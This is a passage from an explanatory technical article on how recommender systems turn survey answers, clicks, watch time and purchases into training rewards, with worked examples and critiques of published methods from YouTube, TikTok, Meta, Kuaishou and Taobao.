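|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 78.0% |
| Retentive Relevance | How likely the user is to return "to view more posts like this" | 63,708 | 83.0% |
| Worth Your Time | "Was this video worth your time?" | 76,263 | 78.0% |
| Interest Matching | "To what extent does this video match your interests?" | 58,872 | 78.2% |

Only Retentive Relevance made a significant difference. It raised accuracy from 73% to 76% for people with little recorded history, and an answer of "very likely" added 8.3 percentage points to the predicted chance that they would return.

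Unsurprisingly, people can help predict their own behaviour. But someone who opens the app every evening out of habit may well answer "likely" after almost any video, and that answer would contain a lot of information about the user and little about the video. A recommender needs information about the video because it chooses between videos for one person.

The ranking system also has to work without the answers. For nearly every impression, it uses a second model's estimate, p, of the probability that the user would answer "likely" or "very likely". That model has to rely on much the same records as the baseline, so the five-point gain in accuracy doesn't carry over to ranking. The score of a video becomes

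$$\text{score} = \text{base} + \alpha\,[p>0.76] - \beta\,[p<0.38]\,(0.38-p)$$

Each square bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't, and α and β set the strength of the two adjustments. Videos with p = 0.80 and p = 0.95 both gain α. A video with p = 0.50 gets no adjustment because it falls between the two thresholds. At p = 0.18 the video loses 0.2β, and the loss grows as p falls. The researchers chose the upper threshold so that 80% of the predictions above it were correct, and the lower one so that 60% of those below it were.

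In a 14-day test, sessions per user rose by 0.030%, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.026. That is about three extra sessions for every 10,000, and the true figure could be close to zero. The paper gives its changes in percentage points, but sessions are a count, so per cent is the only reading that makes sense. Although the survey question was about coming back, it reduced complaints far more than it increased return visits. Negative feedback fell by 1.5%, reported content by 1.4% and taps on "not interested" by 2.6%.

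The 2025 preprint by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues presented the measure as a way to capture long-term satisfaction. The published version limits the claim to returns over a short period, though its subtitle still refers to "Long-Term User Value".

The Interest Matching question had no significant effect on the prediction of returns, yet Meta reports that ranking by UTIS, which uses the same question word for word, improves retention. Both findings can be true, because answers that don't help to predict who returns can still help a recommender choose what to show. For example, two people might each give cooking videos a 5 and football videos a 1, though one opens the app daily and the other weekly. Their identical answers don't help to predict which of them will be back tomorrow. But the recommender can use those answers to show them more cooking and less football, and both might then come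 back more often.

How well a survey question's answers predict who returns is therefore a poor basis for choosing which question to use in ranking. A better test is to rank by the answers for a random group of users and see whether more of them return. UTIS has been tested this way, but the company has not published a retention figure, so outsiders cannot compare its effect with the 0.03% from Retentive Relevance.

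### Keeping the questions that predict returns

Platforms choose survey questions partly by what the answers predict. Several told the workshop that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention and that others didn't, depending on the wording and how they defined retention. Yu and colleagues mention a strong correlation between the share of "like" answers in TikTok's surveys and the number of daily users.

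Teams have good reasons to want survey answers to be linked to later behaviour. An answer unrelated to anything people later do may be little more than random tapping. A team that wants to give up some clicks for better survey answers also has to persuade colleagues responsible for growth, and a link to retention is the argument most likely to work.

But suppose a company tries twenty questions and keeps the one whose answers best predict return visits. It cannot then cite those answers as independent evidence that people return because they are satisfied, since it would have dropped a question that showed otherwise. "Do you wish you had stopped watching earlier?" might be an excellent measure of regret and still be rejected, because people who regret their evenings on an app often come back. Such a person could also truthfully answer "very likely" to the Retentive Relevance question. The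 reward still consists of users' statements, but the company has used a business metric to choose which statements count.

Platforms also choose survey questions by criteria other than retention. Several experimented with wording until they found questions whose answers matched their existing measures of quality. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose "good for the world" as a question because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a platform can search for an innocuous question to justify a more controversial intervention. In a 15-day Facebook test in 2020, ranking political posts partly by predicted answers to a "worth your time" question cut views of misinformation by 12%.

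A simple safeguard would be to choose a survey question for its meaning, before checking what it predicts, and to publish the results for rejected questions too. Bakhshi and colleagues did part of this by reporting the two surveys that didn't help.

### Predicted satisfaction as a multiplier

Google has used predicted survey answers in reinforcement learning, where they can change the reward for every item a user consumes. *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction*, by Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, describes a test on a large, unnamed commercial platform. The platform asks users to rate a recent item from one to five stars, and about 2% respond. The researchers first looked at more than two million rated items and found that people who had finished the same proportion of an item often gave it very different ratings.

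Their recommender has two outputs that share most of one network. One chooses items, and the other *imputes* satisfaction, which means that it fills in the missing survey answer with a predicted probability that the user would give four or five stars. The reward for an item is

$$R = R_{\text{engagement}} \times R_{\text{satisfaction}}$$

In the simplest version, the second factor is the imputed probability p. Ten minutes of viewing at p = 0.9 would then earn a reward of 9, and twelve minutes at p = 0.7 would earn 8.4. These rewards are so close that a slightly longer view can easily make up for lower satisfaction. In live tests, this version reduced unsatisfying engagement but didn't significantly increase satisfying engagement. A version with a cut-off was more successful. Its factor is p when p is above 0.75 and zero when p is below it, so the ten-minute view would still earn 9 but the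 twelve-minute view would earn nothing.

Compared with a recommender that used engagement alone, the version with the cut-off increased "satisfied engagement" by 0.23% and reduced unsatisfied engagement by 0.93% over a month. Both measures rely on another model's predictions of survey answers, so they are only partly independent of the reward. Actual survey answers also improved, with 0.48% more five-star ratings and 1.89% fewer ratings of one or two stars. Likes rose by 0.53% and dismissals fell by 3.03%, although the satisfaction model had used neither as an input or a target. The change affected only one of several candidate generators, which makes these small effects more impressive.

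A prediction of 0.6 can mean that the user would probably be lukewarm, or that the model has too little data on the user or the item for a confident prediction. The cut-off sets the reward to zero in both cases, a problem that these averages would not show. It seems most likely to affect new users and unusual subjects, and collecting extra survey answers about them would be one way to reduce it.

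### Asking about bad experiences

A satisfaction question doesn't reveal why someone disliked a video. TikTok therefore runs a second survey, which asks whether a video is suitable for the platform. Anyone who answers "no" or "only for 18+" gets a list of reasons, among them that the video is sexually suggestive, hateful, violent or spammy. The model that Yu and colleagues trained has a separate output for each reason, and the ranking formula adds them all up:

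$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i\,p_i + \text{other scores}$$

Here p<sub>i</sub> is the predicted probability that the user would choose complaint i, and w<sub>i</sub> is the complaint's weight. If the "sexually suggestive" complaint had a weight of −2, a video with a 10% chance of receiving it would lose 0.2 points. The same video would lose less for a user who is unlikely to object, whereas a single rule would treat it the same for everyone.

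After TikTok launched the model, reports fell by 1.75%, dislikes by 2.57% and the share of survey answers that called a video inappropriate by 2.06%. In a separate test of the nonresponse correction, the share of answers with a sexual-content complaint fell by 1.44% unweighted and 3.9% weighted, which suggests that people who rarely answer surveys benefited more than those who often do. However, the weights came from the same model of who answers surveys that was used in training, so an error in that model would affect both the recommender and its evaluation.

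Most users answer too few surveys for anyone to check whether the model ranks videos correctly for a given person, so Yu and colleagues used reports and dislikes as a substitute for complaints. For sexual content, the basic model's AUC was 0.753 on survey answers from all users together, but 0.668 on reports and dislikes when they compared videos seen by the same user. The comparison is rough because the outcomes differ, but it fits the worry about Retentive Relevance that survey models may be better at distinguishing between people than between videos.

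### Wording and accuracy

Small changes in a survey question can change the reward. Workshop participants had often found significant differences between asking users whether a post makes them angry and whether it would make other people angry, and between asking "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" A user can sincerely answer yes to one question and no to the other, so a platform has to decide which judgement it wants before it can call either answer wrong.

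Participants also found it hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, because most posts meet the low standard of being worth someone's time. If 90% of the answers are 4 or 5 and both count as satisfied, a model that always predicts "satisfied" is right 90% of the time but useless for ranking. YouTube has dealt with this by making finer distinctions at the top of the scale, with options from "not good" through "good" and "very good" to "absolutely outstanding". Christakopoulou and colleagues instead gave ratings of one to three stars three or five times the normal weight in training, then adjusted the predictions to restore the true proportions. Facebook's interest survey seems less affected, since only about 39% of its answers counted as a match, unless Meta set a very high threshold for a match.

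Even with a good question, predictions of survey answers are weak. One platform told the workshop that its predicted and actual answers typically correlated at about 0.2, though better results were possible in some cases. A correlation of 0.2 means the predictions account for 4% (0.2 squared) of the variation in answers. If a video's prediction is two standard deviations above average, its expected answer is only 0.4 standard deviations above average. That gain is worth having over millions of impressions, but the prediction for one person and one video is not much better than a guess.

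Noise in the answers explains part of this, but it can hardly explain all of it. Some people tap at random, a problem that Yu and colleagues leave to future work. But if two answers by the same person about the same video had a correlation of 0.5, a perfect model's predictions could still have a correlation of about 0.71 (the square root of 0.5) with the answers. For noise alone to reduce that to 0.2, the answers would have to be almost meaningless. Several platforms also found that the same model worked better for some subjects and users than for others, so an acceptable average may hide poor predictions about, say, politics.

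*Mend the Measurement Gap*, a recent Google paper on YouTube Shorts, gives survey answers a more modest role. It treats them as one of several imperfect measurements of a hidden preference, alongside watch time, likes and dislikes. The model represents each impression by three hidden numbers: how much the user consumes, how actively they respond, and whether the response is positive or negative. Survey answers help estimate the third. Where a user gave no answer, training skips the survey term, so a missing answer doesn't count as dissatisfaction. The ranking score uses the first and third numbers but not the second, because an active response may be an angry one. In a 14-day test, the system raised YouTube's main measure of viewer enjoyment by 2.67%.

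## Clicks, dwell time and watch time

Users rarely answer surveys, but every view leaves some record of behaviour. The simplest record is the click, which takes no extra effort from the user and costs the platform almost nothing to store. It is harder to interpret a click, or the lack of one.

### What a missing click means

People give both high and low ratings, but a viewing log doesn't record which programmes they rejected. A model trained only on recorded viewings could predict "yes" for every user and every programme without error. It therefore also has to learn from missing viewings, which are ambiguous because someone who didn't watch a programme may dislike it, may never have heard of it, or may have been watching another channel.

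Hu, Koren and Volinsky, in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (2008), dealt with this by turning each observation into a guess and a degree of confidence in that guess. Let r<sub>ui</sub> be the number of times user u watched programme i, so that 0.7 means 70% of one showing. The guess p<sub>ui</sub> is 1 if r<sub>ui</sub> is above zero and 0 otherwise. The confidence is

$$c_{ui} = 1 + \alpha\,r_{ui}$$

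and α = 40 worked well. Training then minimises

$$\sum_{u,i} c_{ui}\,(p_{ui}-v_u\cdot q_i)^2+\lambda\left(\sum_u\lVert v_u\rVert^2+\sum_i\lVert q_i\rVert^2\right)$$

where v<sub>u</sub> and q<sub>i</sub> are lists of numbers for the user's tastes and the programme's character, as in matrix factorisation for ratings. Suppose the model predicts 0.5. If the user never watched the programme, the error costs 0.25. If the user watched it once, the same error costs 41 times as much, or 10.25. The model can therefore predict a high value for a programme the user hasn't seen at little cost, and those are the programmes worth recommending.

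A larger r<sub>ui</sub> raises the confidence but leaves the guess at 1. The number of viewings is a poor measure of how much someone likes a film or series, because they may watch a favourite film once and a merely pleasant series every week.

The sum covers every pair of user and programme. Hu and colleagues had data from about 300,000 set-top boxes and 17,000 programmes, which makes 5.1 billion pairs, of which only 32 million had any viewing. They held the programmes' lists fixed and solved for the users' lists exactly, then did the reverse, and repeated this about ten times. All blanks have the same weight of 1, so the method can compute their shared contribution once and then adjust it for the few programmes each user watched.

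The training data covered four weeks of viewing, and the test data covered the next week, excluding programmes the household had already watched. The model ranked all programmes, and its score is the average position of those that people went on to watch, where 0% is the top and random order gives 50%.

| Method | Average position |
|---|---|
| Most popular programmes first | 16.46% |
| Amount of viewing treated like a rating | 13.40% |
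| Similar programmes to those watched | 10.74% |
| Yes-or-no guess, equal confidence | 10.49% |
| Yes-or-no guess, weighted by confidence | 8.56% |

Treating the amount of viewing as a rating did worse than ignoring the amount. Using confidence weights did better still, mostly by distinguishing programmes a user had watched, even briefly, from those they had not. For this test, Hu and colleagues replaced r<sub>ui</sub> in the confidence formula with a logarithm, because some video recorders had logged hundreds of showings. With their settings, a full viewing counted for only about a third more than watching 1% of a programme.

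They also had to allow for televisions left on while nobody is watching, so the third programme in a row on one channel got half the normal weight, and the fifth about 2%. The test could still only check whether the model ranked watched programmes highly. A programme the viewer would have hated could appear near the top of the list and affect the score only by pushing watched programmes down.

### Position and clickbait

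Unlike a television company, an online service logs which items it displayed, so it can separate the items a user saw listed but didn't click from those the user was never shown. Ignoring a displayed item is better evidence of a lack of interest than never being shown it. But users don't look at everything on the screen, and they look at the top of a list more than the bottom, so an item gets more clicks in a high position than it would lower down. This effect is called *position bias*.

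A simple model splits the chance of a click in two:

$$P(\text{click}) = P(\text{user looks}\mid\text{position}) \times P(\text{click}\mid\text{user looks},\text{item})$$

Suppose 80% of users look at the first position and 20% look at the tenth. The video in first position is clicked on 8% of impressions, and the video in tenth position is clicked on 4%. Among users who looked, the click rates are 10% and 20%, so the video in tenth position is twice as appealing although its raw click rate is half as high. A recommender trained on the raw rates would keep the weaker video at the top, where it would continue to get more clicks.

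If the platform knows how likely users are to look at each position, it can correct the clicks by propensity weighting, as with ratings. It can estimate those chances by randomly swapping the order of items for a small share of users. *How YouTube is Recommending Your Next Video* (Elfrink, 2019) summarises a 2019 paper in which Google researchers addressed the problem on YouTube by giving clicks near the top of the sidebar less weight in training and clicks further down more. Slashdot's *YouTube is Experimenting With Ways To Make Its Algorithm Even More Addictive* reports that the change significantly increased engagement in a live test.

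Correcting for position gives a better estimate of what people want to click on, but it doesn't address *clickbait*, items that deliver less than their titles or pictures promise. Users decide whether to click before they see the content, so clicks measure only how appealing an item looks beforehand. For example, a misleading video might attract 10 clicks per 100 impressions and please 2 of the viewers who clicked, while an honest one attracts 6 clicks and pleases 5. A recommender that ranks by clicks would place the misleading video higher, even though the honest one pleases more viewers.

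Clicks can be a poor measure of satisfaction. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Recommender Systems* (Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues, 2022) cites studies of online news reading and Spotify listening sessions in which people disliked half of what they had clicked on.

### The same click from different people

Some people click on almost everything, while others click only on what they really want. *On YouTube's recommendation system* gives a similar example about sharing. If someone shares every video, even those they rate one or two stars, YouTube gives their shares little weight when recommending videos to them. A fixed reward, such as 1 point per click and 5 per share, ignores these differences between people.

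Maghakian and colleagues tried to learn what each user's responses mean without assigning points by hand. They used *interaction-grounded learning*, in which the reward is hidden and the system has to infer it from the user's responses. They assumed that users differ in how they express satisfaction, but that each user expresses it in the same way for every item.

The system learns to guess which item a user saw from the user's response. Suppose it shows one of ten images, each with a 10% chance. One user clicks on everything, so after a click each image still has a 10% chance of being the one shown, and the click gives no information about that user's tastes. Another user clicks only on dogs, which appear in two of the ten images. After this user clicks, each dog image has a 50% chance of being the one shown. Because this user's clicks depend strongly on the image, they must express a reaction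 to it.

The system infers a reaction when the chance of the image more than doubles. The threshold follows from an assumption that each user is indifferent to more than half of what they see. For a response that expresses indifference, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{item}\mid\text{response})=\frac{P(\text{indifferent}\mid\text{item})\,P(\text{item})}{P(\text{indifferent})}<2\,P(\text{item})$$

because the first factor on top is at most 1 and the denominator is more than ½. An increase beyond double therefore rules out indifference. It doesn't reveal whether the reaction was good or bad, since a user might also reserve a particular response for images they can't stand.

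To tell the two apart, Maghakian and colleagues use three reward states: satisfied (+1), indifferent (0) and dissatisfied (−1). A press of the dislike button is definitely negative and earns −1. Any other strong reaction earns a small positive reward α, which is the assumed share of dissatisfied users who press dislike. It may seem odd to give a positive reward to a skip that could well express annoyance, but the average has the right sign. If 20% of dissatisfied users press dislike and the rest skip, α is 0.2, and an item they can't stand earns on average

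$$0.2\times(-1)+0.8\times 0.2=-0.04$$

while an item they enjoy earns 0.2. In simulations with these proportions, the system learned users' preferences although 80% of the dissatisfaction took the form of skips.

A version with only two states treated every strong reaction as satisfaction. On data from an image recommender with hundreds of millions of users, it produced 34% more dislikes and 5% fewer likes than the existing system, which used a reward that engineers had tuned by hand. The three-state version produced 7% more clicks, 3% more likes and 7% more dislikes, but none of these differences was statistically significant. It therefore roughly matched the hand-tuned reward, which had relied on about ten times as much historical data.

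Maghakian and colleagues conclude that a recommender needs at least three reward states. Their results support this for a system that has to learn what users' responses mean. An engineer who already knows which responses are good could use two states, 1 for satisfaction and 0 for everything else, without rewarding the recommender for dislikes. But this would score a video that bored someone the same as one that disgusted them, so a third state is useful there too.

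### From clicks to time

Another way to deal with misleading clicks is to measure how long the user stays afterwards. If someone opens an article and leaves after four seconds, the headline was probably exaggerated. Maghakian and colleagues describe a common rule that counts a click as meaningful only if the user stays for at least 30 seconds. They cite *Beyond Clicks* by Yi, Hong and colleagues (2014) for the reasoning that satisfied readers stay longer.

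A fixed threshold is crude, because the right one depends on the topic, the length of the page and how easy it is to read. At 240 words a minute, a 100-word news item takes 25 seconds to read. A 30-second threshold would therefore exclude someone who read the item with interest, but also include someone who gave up on a long essay after 40 seconds.

Platforms also use different thresholds for counting a view, which makes their figures hard to compare. YouTube's public view count for ordinary videos used to require about 30 seconds of watching, although the company never published the exact rule. In August 2026, YouTube switched to counting a view as soon as a video starts, according to The Next Web's *YouTube view counts will rise on 24 August*. Before the change, one developer lost a sponsorship because his 100,000 views looked like poor value beside another creator's 70,000 on X, where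 two seconds of watching counts as a view. YouTube still reports the stricter count to creators as "engaged views" and uses it to share revenue.

YouTube had moved its suggested videos from clicks towards watch time much earlier, in March 2012, and did the same for search later that year, according to Adweek's *YouTube Puts More Focus On Time Watched Over Views*. In a blog post, YouTube said the old system had rewarded videos for attracting clicks, and gave "cleavage thumbnails" as an example. The new system favoured videos that increased total viewing time, including time viewers then spent on other videos. A short clip that led to an hour of viewing could therefore do better than a ten-minute video after which people left.

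The company later illustrated the problem with a tennis fan looking for Wimbledon highlights. The fan clicks on one promising title after another, but the videos show people in their bedrooms talking about the match. Each click counts in favour of the wrong video. Watch time distinguishes these videos from real highlights, because the fan watches each of them for a few seconds and the highlights for 20 minutes.

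Views fell by 20% as soon as YouTube added watch time to its recommendations, but the company kept the change because it believed that clicks were the wrong measure. Its 2012 post argued that more viewing meant happier viewers and created more opportunities for revenue. The revenue claim is easier to verify than the claim about happiness. YouTube has since acknowledged that "not all watchtime is equal", giving the example of staying up late watching random videos.

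A form of clickbait can also inflate watch time. In PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says*, YouTube's Todd Beaupré describes a viewer who keeps watching for a payoff that never comes. A video that keeps postponing its answer can hold viewers to the end, whereas one that only has a misleading title loses them after the click.

### Predicting seconds with a yes-or-no model

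To rank by watch time, a recommender must predict how many seconds of viewing each impression will produce, including the many that produce none. Predicting seconds directly is awkward because a few very long views dominate the squared error. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington et al., 2016) describes a system that instead uses weighted logistic regression, a model for yes-or-no outcomes.

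The outcome is whether the user clicked. Each clicked impression has a weight equal to its watch time in seconds, T<sub>i</sub>, and each unclicked one has a weight of 1. Take N impressions that look identical to the model, k of which led to a click. The model has to give them all the same probability p, and training minimises

$$-\sum_{\text{clicked}}T_i\log p-(N-k)\log(1-p)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives

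$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{\sum_{\text{clicked}} T_i}{N-k}$$

The left side is the *odds*, and the right side is the total watch time divided by the number of unclicked impressions. If clicks are rare, N − k is close to N, so the odds are close to the average watch time per impression. Logistic regression produces a number z for which the odds are e<sup>z</sup>, so the system only has to compute e<sup>z</sup> to estimate this average watch time, measured in seconds.

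With 1,000 impressions, 20 clicks and 100 seconds of viewing per click, the learned odds are 2,000 / 980 = 2.04. The true average is 2,000 / 1,000 = 2.0 seconds per impression, so the estimate is 2% too high. Because clicks are weighted by viewing time, p is no longer the probability of a click. It is about 0.67, far above the click rate of 2%.

If P is the click rate, the odds are too high by a factor of 1/(1 − P). At a click rate of one half, the estimate is twice the true value. *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression*, a blog post, confirms this in a simulation where the true average was 6.28 and the learned odds were 12.61.

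This error changes the ranking because it favours videos with high click rates. If 2% of users click on one video and watch for 100 seconds, and 40% click on another and leave after 5 seconds, both average 2 seconds of watch time per impression. The model's scores for them are 2.04 and 3.33. Clickbait therefore keeps some of its old advantage, even though the formula is meant to count only time. Engineers can remove the error by entering each clicked impression a second time, as an unclicked one with a weight of 1, which makes the denominator N.

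The original method fails in a feed where videos start automatically, because every impression counts as a positive example, so N − k is zero and the odds are infinite. Short-video platforms need another way to predict watch time, and they also have to decide how to interpret a given number of seconds.

### Short clips and long videos

Differences of less than a minute in watch time can change what a short-video feed shows next. Dagtas, Cakmak and Agarwal (2025), in *Simulating User Watch-Time to Investigate Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations*, had automated browsers scroll through YouTube Shorts without logging in. Some played every video for 3 seconds. Others played each video for 3, 15 or 60 seconds, depending on how relevant its title was to a chosen topic. Over 50 videos, the longer viewing roughly doubled the average relevance of the recommendations for a broad topic about Russia,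 from about 0.16 to 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 2. For the South China Sea dispute, it rose by only about 14%. Even with longer viewing, most of the recommendations were off topic.

How a recommender interprets viewing time can change which video scores higher. Suppose someone watches all of a 15-second clip, then watches 60 seconds of a 600-second video and leaves. The long video scores higher on watch time (60 seconds to 15), but the clip scores higher on *completion ratio*, the share of the video that the person watched (100% to 10%).

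The viewer couldn't have watched the clip for more than 15 seconds without replaying it, however much they enjoyed it. They would have had to watch the long video for ten minutes to match the clip's completion ratio. This effect of video length on the measurement is called *duration bias*. Rewarding seconds watched favours long videos, while rewarding completion favours short ones, even if people like both equally.

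### Corrections for length

A natural correction is to compare each view only with views of videos of similar length. In *Relative Advantage Debiasing for Watch-Time Prediction in Short-Video Recommendation*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2025) trace this approach to D2Q, a 2022 method that sorts videos into groups by length and converts each watch time to a *quantile* within its group. A quantile of 0.8 means the view lasted at least as long as 80% of the others in its group.

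Suppose a 60-second view of a ten-minute video is longer than 80% of views of such videos, and half of all views of 15-second clips reach the end. The 60-second view has a quantile of 0.8. The quantile of a finished clip depends on how the method treats ties. Liu and colleagues define a view's quantile as the share of views that lasted no longer than it did, which gives every finished view of the clip about 1.0. If tied views are instead assigned the middle of their range, each gets 0.75. A finished clip therefore ranks above the 60-second view under the first definition but below it under the second. The tie rule decides the ranking because half of the clip's viewers have the same watch time, which can't show which of them liked it most.

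*Counterfactual watch time*, a 2024 method described in *Mend the Measurement Gap*, addresses the ceiling by treating recorded watch time as a cut-off measure of how long the user would have watched if the video had not ended. For the long video, that is 60 seconds, because the viewer chose to stop. For the clip, it is at least 15 seconds, and could be 20 or 200. Medical researchers have the same problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive. This approach seems to give the most accurate description of what a finished clip reveals, but the estimate can't be confirmed from logs, because they don't record how long someone would have kept watching if the clip had been longer.

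Watch time depends on the viewer's habits as well as the video's length, since some people skip quickly and others let everything play. Liu and colleagues, who work at TikTok's owner ByteDance, account for this by calculating two quantiles for each view. The video-side quantile compares the watch time with that of everyone else's views of the same video. The user-side quantile compares it with that of the same person's views of other videos in one of four length groups. The method combines the quantiles by converting each to a number of standard deviations from the average, adding the two and dividing by √2. For example, quantiles of 0.84 and 0.69 correspond to 1.0 and 0.5 standard deviations. The combined value is 1.5/√2 = 1.06, which converts back to a quantile of 0.86.

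On the KuaiRand data, the combined method ordered pairs of views correctly by watch time 71.8% of the time, compared with 71.0% for counterfactual watch time. In a live test, it raised watch time by 0.32% and active days by 0.03%, and reduced skips by 0.86%.

The video-side comparison has a serious drawback. By construction, every video's quantiles average one half, however good the video is. The method therefore removes any real difference in quality that all viewers agree on, along with the influence of length and popularity. It measures only whether this person liked the video more than its other viewers did. The user-side quantile doesn't have this problem, because it compares different videos for the same person. In the live test, the user-side version alone raised watch time by 0.25% and the video-side version alone by 0.06%, which fits this concern, although the video-side version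 increased the number of videos watched by more.

*Distribution-aware debiasing*, a method from Kuaishou described in *DADF* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), addresses the tendency of watch-time models to predict too much for short views and too little for long ones. Some of this error is unavoidable. If someone is equally likely to watch a video for 10 or 50 seconds, the best prediction is 30, which will always be too high or too low. But other errors follow patterns that a second model can learn.

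The second model leaves the existing predictor unchanged and multiplies its output by a correction factor. If the predictor gives 20 seconds and the factor is 1.3, the result is 26 seconds. The model is trained to predict the ratio of actual watch time to the original prediction. Because these ratios behave differently for short and long videos, the system sorts videos into four length groups and trains a separate part of the network for each. It also uses predictions of the user's other responses, which may indicate more engagement than the original prediction suggests.

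In production, the correction reduced the average error by 12.57%. Applying it in the final ranking stage raised time spent per device by 0.65% and reduced the share of views lasting three seconds or less by 0.48%. Applying it in each of two other parts of the system raised time spent per device by about 0.2%. Yang and colleagues found the same pattern of errors within every length group, and they don't claim that length causes it. "Debiasing" in their title means making predictions of watch time more accurate. Even a perfectly accurate prediction would be higher for the 60-second view than for the 15-second one, so their method doesn't remove duration bias from the reward.

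Neither live test shows whether the new scores are closer to what users like. An increase in watch time is good for the company, but it is a strange way to check a method meant to correct watch time. If the old system had shown too many long videos, a successful correction might even have reduced watch time.

### Separating preference from habit

The *Factorized Latent Value Model*, the YouTube Shorts system in *Mend the Measurement Gap*, extends fair comparison from watch time to likes, dislikes, skips and survey answers. For each response, it estimates how much the prediction for a given user and video differs from what the circumstances alone would suggest. Two parts of the model, called *paths*, contribute to this estimate.

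The *baseline path* sees only the video's length, the user's general tendency to respond, and the context of the session. It knows nothing about whether the video suits the user. The *latent path* starts from everything the system knows before it shows the video and compresses this into three hidden numbers, z. For response k, the model adds the two contributions:

$$\ell_k=b_k(x_b)+\gamma_k\,h_k(z)$$

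Here x<sub>b</sub> stands for the circumstances, b<sub>k</sub> is the baseline, h<sub>k</sub> converts the hidden numbers into a contribution for this response, and γ<sub>k</sub> is a learned positive strength. The sum ℓ<sub>k</sub> is the logarithm of the odds, which a logistic function turns into a probability.

If one user likes 1 video in 20 and another likes 1 in 2, their baselines are −2.94 and 0 in log-odds. When the latent path adds 1.5 for both, the predicted chance of a like rises from 5% to 19% for the first user and from 50% to 82% for the second. The model treats this as equal evidence of preference for both, even though the probabilities are very different. For completion, the baseline similarly accounts for people finishing more short clips than long videos.

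The baseline trains only on its own errors, not on those of the combined prediction. The latent path can therefore improve the prediction only by accounting for what the baseline misses. This encourages a clean separation between the two paths but doesn't guarantee one, because the latent path also receives the video's length as an input.

Each of the three hidden numbers, or factors, can influence only some of the predictions. The *consumption* factor explains watch time and completion. The *active response* and *valence* (positive or negative) factors together explain responses such as likes, dislikes and survey answers. Without these restrictions, training could mix the three factors in any way that predicted equally well, and none would have a stable meaning. In three separate training runs, liked videos and videos with explicit negative feedback were 1.7 to 2.0 standard deviations apart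 on valence, so this factor seems to capture whether a response is positive or negative.

The ranking score leaves out active response because including it would promote videos that provoke people as well as videos that please them. The factor is still useful in training because it captures the general readiness to respond, so valence can represent whether the response is positive or negative.

The paper compares the two paths using an accuracy score from 0 to 1, which is higher when more of the model's top predictions are real cases. Even a useful model scores low on rare responses such as dislikes.

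| Response | Baseline path only | Latent path only | Both paths | Previous system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | 0.307 | 0.662 | 0.672 | 0.690 |
| Skip | 0.184 | 0.502 | 0.510 | Different definition |
| Like | 0.186 | 0.072 | 0.319 | 0.252 |
| Dislike | 0.0035 | 0.0035 | 0.0054 | 0.0038 |

The circumstances predict likes much better than the latent path does by itself, which suggests that a like depends heavily on who is watching. The two paths together predict likes far better than either does alone. For completion and skips, nearly all the predictive power comes from the latent path.

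Completion is also the only response that the new model predicts less accurately than the old system did. Accuracy rose slightly for videos longer than a minute and fell for shorter ones. The paper interprets this as progress, arguing that the old system gained accuracy simply because people finish short videos. That may be right, but a model that was just worse at predicting completion for short videos would produce the same figures. Another check supports the paper's interpretation better: predicted watch time rose with video length, while the consumption part of the ranking score stayed almost flat.

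A flat score is correct only if people like short and long videos equally. If users really prefer 40-second videos to 10-second ones, the baseline will remove that preference as if it were a distortion. The model can't separate the two because the data doesn't show how much of the effect of length is real preference. Quantiles within length groups have the same limitation.

The 2.67% rise in YouTube's "primary viewer enjoyment metric" came with no significant change in the metrics the company watches for unwanted side effects. New videos also attracted over 2% more early engagement. The rise in the enjoyment metric looks large beside the other live results for watch time, but the paper doesn't define the metric. If YouTube calculates it from watch time, likes and survey answers, the test used much the same signals as the training, and part of the gain could come from the model learning the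 company's formula. Even an independent metric would be YouTube's own choice of what counts as enjoyment. YouTube already keeps some survey answers out of training to check its predictions of satisfaction, and a result on answers like those would have been much easier to interpret.

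## Purchases and revenue

A shop's records show who paid for what, whereas YouTube has to define viewer enjoyment before it can measure it. But before the shop can use a sale as a reward, someone has to decide which recommendation gets the credit and how much the sale is worth.

Platforms usually credit a conversion to an ad or recommendation that the customer clicked within a set period beforehand. On Google's advertising platform, each advertiser sets this period at between 2 hours and 90 days, according to *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback* (2021). Advertisers also choose whether to count one conversion per click or all of them. A ride-sharing app seeking new customers might count only the first ride, while a game might count many events from the same player. Depending on these settings, the same customer behaviour can produce a reward of 0, 1 or 10. Much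 of the research on these choices comes from advertising, where someone pays for each result and mistakes quickly become expensive.

### Learning from very few buyers

In the Taobao data from *Entire Space Multi-Task Model*, only about 1 click in 180 led to a purchase. A model trained to predict purchases from clicked impressions alone therefore has few purchases to learn from. It also ignores the 96% of impressions that users didn't click.

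People who click on an item are also a biased sample of those who see it. Suppose most people who click on an expensive watch are collectors, and 2% of them buy it. These clicks provide little evidence about whether other people would buy the watch, but the shop needs a prediction for everyone who might see it.

Ma and colleagues addressed both problems by splitting the chance of a sale in two:

$$P(\text{click and buy}\mid x)=P(\text{click}\mid x)\times P(\text{buy}\mid \text{click},x)$$

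Here x is everything the system knows about the user, the item and the occasion. Every impression has a recorded outcome for "click" and for "click and buy", since someone who didn't click certainly didn't click and buy. Both can therefore train on all impressions. One network estimates the click probability p, another estimates the probability q of buying after a click, and training minimises

$$L=\sum_i \ell(y_i,\,p_i)+\sum_i \ell(y_i z_i,\,p_i q_i)$$

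where y is 1 for a click, z is 1 for a purchase, and ℓ measures the prediction error. No term compares q with the purchases directly. The second network learns only through the product.

Multiplying probabilities, as in the first formula, avoids the impossible results that can come from estimating its left and middle probabilities separately and then dividing. Click probabilities are small, and dividing by a small number magnifies errors. Suppose the true chances are 0.2% for a click and 0.1% for a click and purchase, so half of those who click will buy. If a model estimated the click probability at 0.08% but got the other probability right, dividing would put that share at 125%.

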